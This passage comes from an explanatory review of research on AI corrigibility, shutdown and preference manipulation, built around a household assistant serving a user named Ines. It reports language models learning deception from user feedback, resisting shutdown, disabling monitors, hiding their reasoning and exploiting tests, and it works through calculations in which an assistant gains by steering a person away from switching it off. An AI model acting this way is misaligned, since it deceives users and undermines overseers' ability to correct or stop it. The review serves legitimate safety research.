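The long-term system got the most engagement, but the content it led people to choose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. It moved users' preferences away from where they started and into one region. The short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. This shift serves partly to make users more predictable, and it is the closest any of these experiments comes to the incentive in the calculation above. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built the simulation so that a system would act on that incentive, and they note that not every real setting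 has this property.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2 percent of users in a therapy setting would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with the rest.

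In one setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and those who did it had a good experience and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers, so more users went ahead. This is steering, but the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers didn't track lasting changes in anyone's preferences. In the other settings, the model mostly won approval without having to change what users wanted.

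Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Newer experiments use real people and much stronger models, and they find that AI systems can shift preferences without being trained to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI system or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a human. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

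The effect held for people who had first wanted a human. Conversely, people who had first chosen AI but talked to a human became more likely to choose a human. This resembles the pull towards past experience in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people. Daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted their preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

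Repeated use of an assistant may affect people more than personalization does. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek advice from language models every day for five days. Some models drew on earlier conversations or a survey about the user, and others did not. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use. An assistant could therefore shift someone's preferences through daily use alone, even if its designers had removed every incentive for it to do so.

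### Whether any experiment shows stabilizing

Other recent studies find that AI systems make people more settled in views they already hold. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a number rule with a chatbot's help. With an unmodified GPT model, their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. A chatbot instructed to supply confirming evidence had an indistinguishable effect. Other people were shown random examples of the true rule, including numbers that contradicted their guesses.

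*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar effect on personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the live experiment, participants discussed a real dispute with a model that either flattered them or didn't. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

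These results resemble freezing more closely than anything in the simulations does. A person who becomes surer of their position is harder to change and easier to predict. But the studies measured beliefs and judgments over a short period and didn't test whether people's preferences changed more slowly afterwards. The models also gained nothing in the experiments from making people predictable.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how a whole population could get stuck. In their model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same fixed quantity. The system learns from what people believe and reports the result back to them. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own views, and the system then learns from their increased confidence. If there are N participants including the system, λ₁ is the weight the system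 gives to people's reports and λ₂ the weight they give to its own, the group locks in to a false belief when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one system, this kind of lock-in happens if each side gives the other's reports slightly more than a tenth of the weight their stated confidence would justify. With only Ines and her assistant, the product of the two weights has to exceed 1, so at least one of them must give the other's reports more weight than their stated confidence would justify. A household assistant that learns from one person is therefore much less prone to this lock-in than a model that millions of people share.

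Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, and the simulated people's opinions on disputed topics started widely spread and ended close together. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases variety increased over time. The pattern fits their hypothesis, but it concerns the spread of ideas across a population, which can become more uniform while each person in it continues to change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that findings often conflict on whether recommender systems narrow what people consume.

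The experiments give good evidence of steering and some evidence that AI systems entrench beliefs. None of them shows an agent slowing a person's preference drift to make the person easier to serve. Mayer's grid worlds don't test this either, because the experimenter, not the robot, set how often the goal moved.

A direct test would compare two assistants that differ only in whether they gain from their users' future predictability. It would measure how quickly preferences changed in both groups of users and in people with no assistant. The choice of which preferences to measure would matter. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people were shown the instructions they had written for an ideal AI system about 22 months earlier, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing the old answer may have encouraged some of them to agree. Even so, preferences that change this slowly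 would leave an assistant little change to prevent, and a study lasting a few weeks would be unlikely to detect any effect. Tastes in food or music might be better to study.

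## Designs that keep correction possible without relying on drift

Drift keeps an assistant unsure of what Ines wants, but it also gives the assistant a reason to stop her preferences from changing. A design that doesn't rely on drift must therefore make the agent accept correction even when it is nearly certain of her preferences, and must give it nothing to gain by keeping those preferences fixed. Researchers have proposed several designs that meet one of these requirements. Most of them write little about changing preferences, so readers often have to infer how the designs would handle drift.

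### Ignoring reward that comes from changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) address the second test in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's preferences are a leading example. Designers could penalize bad changes in preferences only if they could say which preferences are good, so Farquhar and colleagues stop the agent from getting any reward through its effect on preferences.

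In their causal diagram, arrows run from the agent's action to ordinary state, such as the temperature of Ines's flat, and to delicate state, here her preferences. Each kind of state also affects the other over time, and both affect the reward. The diagram allows an incentive to control her preferences exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through her preferences to the reward. A path-specific objective removes the arrows to her preferences from the action and anything it changes. It then uses the preferences she would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

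Let a be the action, ā the default action, and θ(a) the course her preferences take after a. An ordinary agent maximizes E[U(a, θ(a))], while a path-specific agent maximizes E[U(a, θ(ā))].

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects 10. If the person's position is the protected variable, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

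The same calculation removes the incentive to stabilize Ines's preferences. When the boiler couldn't reach the 22 degrees she liked, an ordinary assistant stood to gain up to 100 units by getting her used to 21. If she would go on liking 22 when left alone, a path-specific assistant uses that preference to score both the plan that changes her and the plan that doesn't, so it gains nothing by changing her. It also gains nothing by freezing her tastes, because it scores its plans as if her tastes had kept drifting.

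The result depends on the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding preferences at their present value. The last is the easiest, but an assistant that used it would plan as if Ines's preferences would never change. It might sign a three-year contract for her current favorite dinners, even though it would notice next month that she had tired of them.

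A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. All three defaults slowed the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some change, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The method is safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. Designers also need a causal model of the person, and when there is more than one step, no experiment can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions.

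A path-specific objective that protects only preferences doesn't help with the first test, because an assistant that was sure it served Ines well would still prefer to stay on. Designers can protect her shutdown order instead. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, discuss one such method, causal indifference. The agent prepares both for receiving the order and for not receiving it, but plans as if its actions couldn't affect which happens. It then has no incentive to influence the order, though it may do so by accident. In one of their examples, manipulating the person raises the agent's reward for a reason unrelated to shutdown. The person then sometimes fails to order a shutdown they want, and the average result is worse than switching the agent off.

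### Conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt's definition of a "shutdown instructable" agent doesn't depend on what the agent believes. It has three conditions. Obedience means that the agent shuts down when told to. Vigilance means that the person orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, given the information she has. Caution means that shutdown leaves her, on average, at or above a neutral level of zero.

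An agent that is obedient, cautious and makes sure the person is vigilant can't harm her on average. Because she is vigilant, she orders shutdown whenever it is the better option, and because the agent is obedient, it complies. In all other cases, leaving it on is at least as good. The average outcome is therefore no worse than if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would not harm her on average. Without caution, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

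A fully confident agent can satisfy all three conditions. These conditions also protect a person who changes her mind. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that if the person's preferences and behavior were different, the agent would still do at least as well for her as shutting down would, provided the change didn't make her less vigilant. The theorem compares alternative versions of one situation and doesn't model preferences that drift while the agent works.

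An agent may also stop at the right times without being told. Carey and Everitt call it shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the person's information implies that continuing would be worse. They prove that a CIRL agent, which maximizes the person's reward while learning what it is, has this property under four conditions:

- Its observations tell it what the person prefers.
- Its decision settles whether it shuts down.
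- The person never orders shutdown when continuing would be better.
- Apart from her preferences, it sees everything she sees.

Certainty helps here because an agent that knows Ines's preferences can tell when it should stop. But if it knew them before she spoke, it would be relying on its own judgment. A separate theorem states when a shutdown-aligned agent must let her give an informed order and then follow it. The agent must be cautious, control its own shutdown and not simply shut down every time. It must also be uncertain enough to think shutdown might be the better option whenever she orders it or fails to be vigilant. Drift could help maintain that uncertainty, though Carey and Everitt don't make this argument.

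The difference matters if the agent can distort what people say. In another of their examples, an operator wants one of three actions, and manipulation shifts the operator's report by one, so an operator who wants the first action asks for the second. A CIRL agent that expects this effect manipulates the operator, corrects for the shift and takes the right action, averaging more than two thirds of a unit. If the operator reports honestly despite the manipulation, the agent's correction leads it to the wrong action, and it averages minus two thirds. An agent that leaves the operator alone and follows the report gets two thirds either way.

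Meeting the three conditions is not enough to pass the second test. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could meet them and still alter a person's mood or preferences, as long as it did enough good that she wanted it left on. For example, an assistant could meet all three while freezing Ines's tastes, if it ran her household well enough that she wanted to keep it on.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any reward subject to the three conditions. But two of these, vigilance and caution, depend on the person's true utility function, and a designer who had that function would need an off switch much less. In practice, designers would have to approximate the conditions, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or by favoring actions with small or reversible effects.

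### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts deference into the agent's own utility function. The agent scores its behavior on five terms, from the most heavily weighted to the least:

1. waiting for the human's approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. having little irreversible impact
5. doing the task well

Waiting scores +1 on the first term, deference, and acting without approval scores −1, whatever the agent believes about the human's preferences. If deference has a weight of 100, and the task has a weight of 1 and is worth between −10 and 10, waiting gains 200 units over acting on deference, while acting can gain at most 20 on the task. The theorem requires gaps between the weights wide enough to cover the intermediate terms too.

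In a single round, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task. This holds even if the human is irrational or lacks information, so the agent passes the first test completely. But it also has to wait when waiting is harmful. In the file-deletion game with two versions of an operating system, an assistant that couldn't tell the human which code it had would average 1 by always waiting, while the best strategy averages 1.75. Guaranteeing that the human benefits on average also requires Carey and Everitt's assumptions of vigilance and caution.

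If a system learns the five terms imperfectly, the single-round bound on its chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors and falls as the gaps widen. The version for many rounds has a much stricter condition. Each safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task reward. The smallest margin is at most the weight on low impact, and B is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9.

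That limit is an inference from the theorem's conditions, and the paper doesn't state it. An agent with a longer horizon might still behave well, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. At a weekly γ of one ninth, freezing Ines's preferences would be worth only about 0.001 units to the assistant, compared with 7.5 units at a γ of 0.99. So the guarantee covers only agents that care so little about the future that they have almost no reason to stabilize anyone's preferences.

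The paper doesn't discuss changing preferences, and its low-impact term could give an agent a reason to prevent such changes. That term measures impact against a baseline in which the world stays exactly as it is. If designers included Ines's tastes in what the agent should leave undisturbed, it would be penalized for expected changes in them, even those it hadn't caused. It could avoid the penalty by keeping her tastes the same, and the design ranks low impact above the task.

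### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an existing goal into one that makes an agent accept updates, including shutdown. The designer first gives the agent an effortless way to refuse any update, so it has no reason to work to prevent one. The designer then rewards each action by the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and does not care about later rewards.

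Suppose an agent can walk directly to a target worth 10, with a 50 percent chance of a shutdown order on the way. It can also make a detour to disable the signal, which reduces the value to 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal and refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
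| Disable the signal and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent goes directly to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that the method makes any goal corrigible if the goal places no value on which goal the agent has. The agent also achieves the original goal as well as before, up to the first request for an update. This performance result assumes that the same action leads to the same outcomes whichever goal the agent has. Every way of blocking updates must also have at least a slight disadvantage for the agent, or it will have no reason to avoid blocking them.

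Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed that they meant to. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time without the transformed goal and 1 percent of the time with it. Their attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell from about 17 percent of the time to almost none. But they still tried to exploit the tests in about 92 percent of cases, so the transformed goal changed how they treated the monitor but not how they did the task.

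The transformation passes the first test because it doesn't rely on uncertainty. But Hudson leaves it to Carroll and colleagues to address which of a person's changing preferences to serve, and the method appears to fail the second test because it ranks actions as the original goal did, except for the choice to accept updates. If freezing Ines's preferences was worth 7.5 units under the original goal with updates refused, it adds the same 7.5 units to the reward under the transformed goal. Freezing her preferences would also make her less likely to request an update, since a change in what she wants is one of the main reasons to request one. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else it does.

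### Incomplete preferences and a command that comes first

One of the two ideas Benavoli and colleagues combine is to let the agent represent incomplete preferences, where a person ranks one option above another only if it is better by all her standards. Ines may find one dinner tastier and another healthier, with no overall preference between them. If the assistant makes her choose, she may pick the first on Monday and the second on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose like this looks irrational to the agent, which weakens its reason to defer. An assistant looking for drift could also mistake Ines's reversals for changes of taste.

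Allowing incomplete preferences corrects that mistake, but it doesn't make an agent that has no uncertainty defer to a fallible person. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no option beats waiting if the person is rational, but that some other option always beats waiting if she makes mistakes and the agent has no uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues' second idea is to put obeying a shutdown command ahead of any task. They use a lexicographic utility, which compares plans first by whether they obey the command and uses the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then justify disobedience, however sure the agent is that they would help. A large finite bonus for obeying doesn't guarantee this, because enough small tasks can outweigh it. If obeying scores 100 and each task scores 1, an agent that could finish 200 more tasks by blocking shutdown would block it. An infinite bonus doesn't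 work either, because every obedient plan then has the same infinite score and the agent can't choose between tasks.

The guarantee assumes that the value of obeying doesn't depend on the task and that people make no mistakes about the command itself. It also assumes that the system can be shut down safely, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building in the priority, because an agent that learned it from examples might come to favor shutting down or staying on regardless of what the person said.

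They don't discuss how decisions unfold over time, so they don't treat drift. Their model takes the command as given, so it doesn't rule out the agent influencing that command. Obeying an order to stay on scores as highly on the first comparison as obeying an order to shut down. If the agent can influence which order Ines gives, task performance decides between the two, and the agent will prefer the order that lets it keep working. It would never disobey her, but it could gain by making her tastes easier to serve or by discouraging her from switching it off.

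Another design uses incomplete preferences to make agents neutral about how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and whose training rewards it for choosing at random between shorter and longer ones. The paper objects that such an agent may pass up any amount of good that takes longer to achieve. If Ines's assistant were built this way, it would be as willing to stop today as to stay for a year in which she wanted its help.

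### Is the problem overstated?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) doubts that shutdown is as hard as this research assumes. It argues against the claim that people would struggle to switch off an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. According to the paper, the usual theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An AI agent's preferences could depend on requests, just as a dog may prefer to eat something disgusting off the pavement but still drop it when told to.

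A request to stop could change the agent's decision because it is evidence that continuing may do serious harm, and because an agent that cares about respecting people will think worse of an outcome in which it ignored them. To expect the agent to resist, one must therefore assume that it is badly confused about what people want, or hardly cares, even when they tell it emphatically.

The paper also finds the experimental evidence weak. In a test of thirteen models, all since overtaken by newer ones, the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent or less in two of the three and to 72 percent in the other, Grok 4. A stronger instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers found that the three models they tested stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply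 or why they wanted the shutdown.

This is a good reply to the claim that a capable agent will defy a clear order, but it is less convincing for an agent that can affect whether the order comes. Suppose the assistant values its continued service at 8 units and counts disobeying Ines as a loss of 20. If she orders a shutdown, it complies, because complying is worth 0 and disobeying is worth −12. Now suppose it thinks there is a one-half chance that she will give the order. Leaving her alone is then worth 4 on average. If it can give up 1 unit to make her feel so dependent on it that she never gives the order, it gets 7, so it gains by preventing an order it would have obeyed.

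The result changes if the assistant thinks her requests contain information it lacks. Suppose that whenever she would order a shutdown, staying on would do 20 units of harm. Preventing the order is then worth −7 on average, so the assistant does better not to steer her. The evidence in her requests therefore protects her from steering only while the assistant thinks she may know better.

A defender could add that an agent that respects Ines would also respect her wish not to be manipulated. This argument holds if she has that wish, the agent recognizes subtle steering as a violation of it, and the agent gains nothing by weakening it. The 2026 paper explicitly does not cover the requirement not to manipulate people.

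*The Veto Variable* examines the same gap for an agent whose goal is human welfare. Such an agent can't achieve its goal by getting rid of humanity, but it may gain by influencing the few people who can override it. Suppose it manipulates 100 overseers, harming each by 5 units, to continue a service worth 0.01 units to each of a million people. The overseers lose 500 units of welfare in total, and the million people gain 10,000. If losing accountable oversight also harmed each of the million by 0.02 units, that further loss of 20,000 would outweigh the gain. Whether manipulation serves the agent's goal therefore depends on what the goal counts as welfare. In Ines's flat the overseer and the beneficiary are the same person, so benefits to others can't outweigh the harm to her. The paper accepts that the incentive reverses when the agent is uncertain of its goal and the person judges well enough.

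### The designs compared

An asterisk marks an answer inferred from how the design works.

| Design | Accepts correction when nearly certain | Gains by stabilizing the person | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective for preferences | Not by itself* | No, but may still change her | A sound forecast of her preferences under the default |
| Obedience, vigilance and caution | Yes | Possibly, if she is still better off with the agent on | A way to check vigilance and caution |
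| CIRL with shutdown alignment | Only if it agrees that shutdown is better | Yes, if it can influence her* | Correct knowledge of her preferences |
| Ranked deference | Yes | Hardly at all under the many-round guarantee, unless the low-impact term favors it* | Accurate safety terms and, over many rounds, little concern for the future* |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | Yes, if the original goal did* | Free refusal, and no free way to block updates |
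| Shutdown command above the task | Yes | Yes* | A clear command that the agent doesn't influence* |
| Concern for people's requests | Yes, once asked | Yes, if steering pays* | An agent that cares how requests come about* |

Hudson's transformation applies to almost any goal, so a designer could in principle combine it with a path-specific objective that protects Ines's preferences. The assistant would then accept updates however certain it was, and would get no reward from changing her tastes. Neither paper tests this combination. The designer would still need a good forecast of how her tastes would have changed without the assistant. Years of well-chosen dinners could also still narrow her tastes, even though the assistant would have no incentive to do this.
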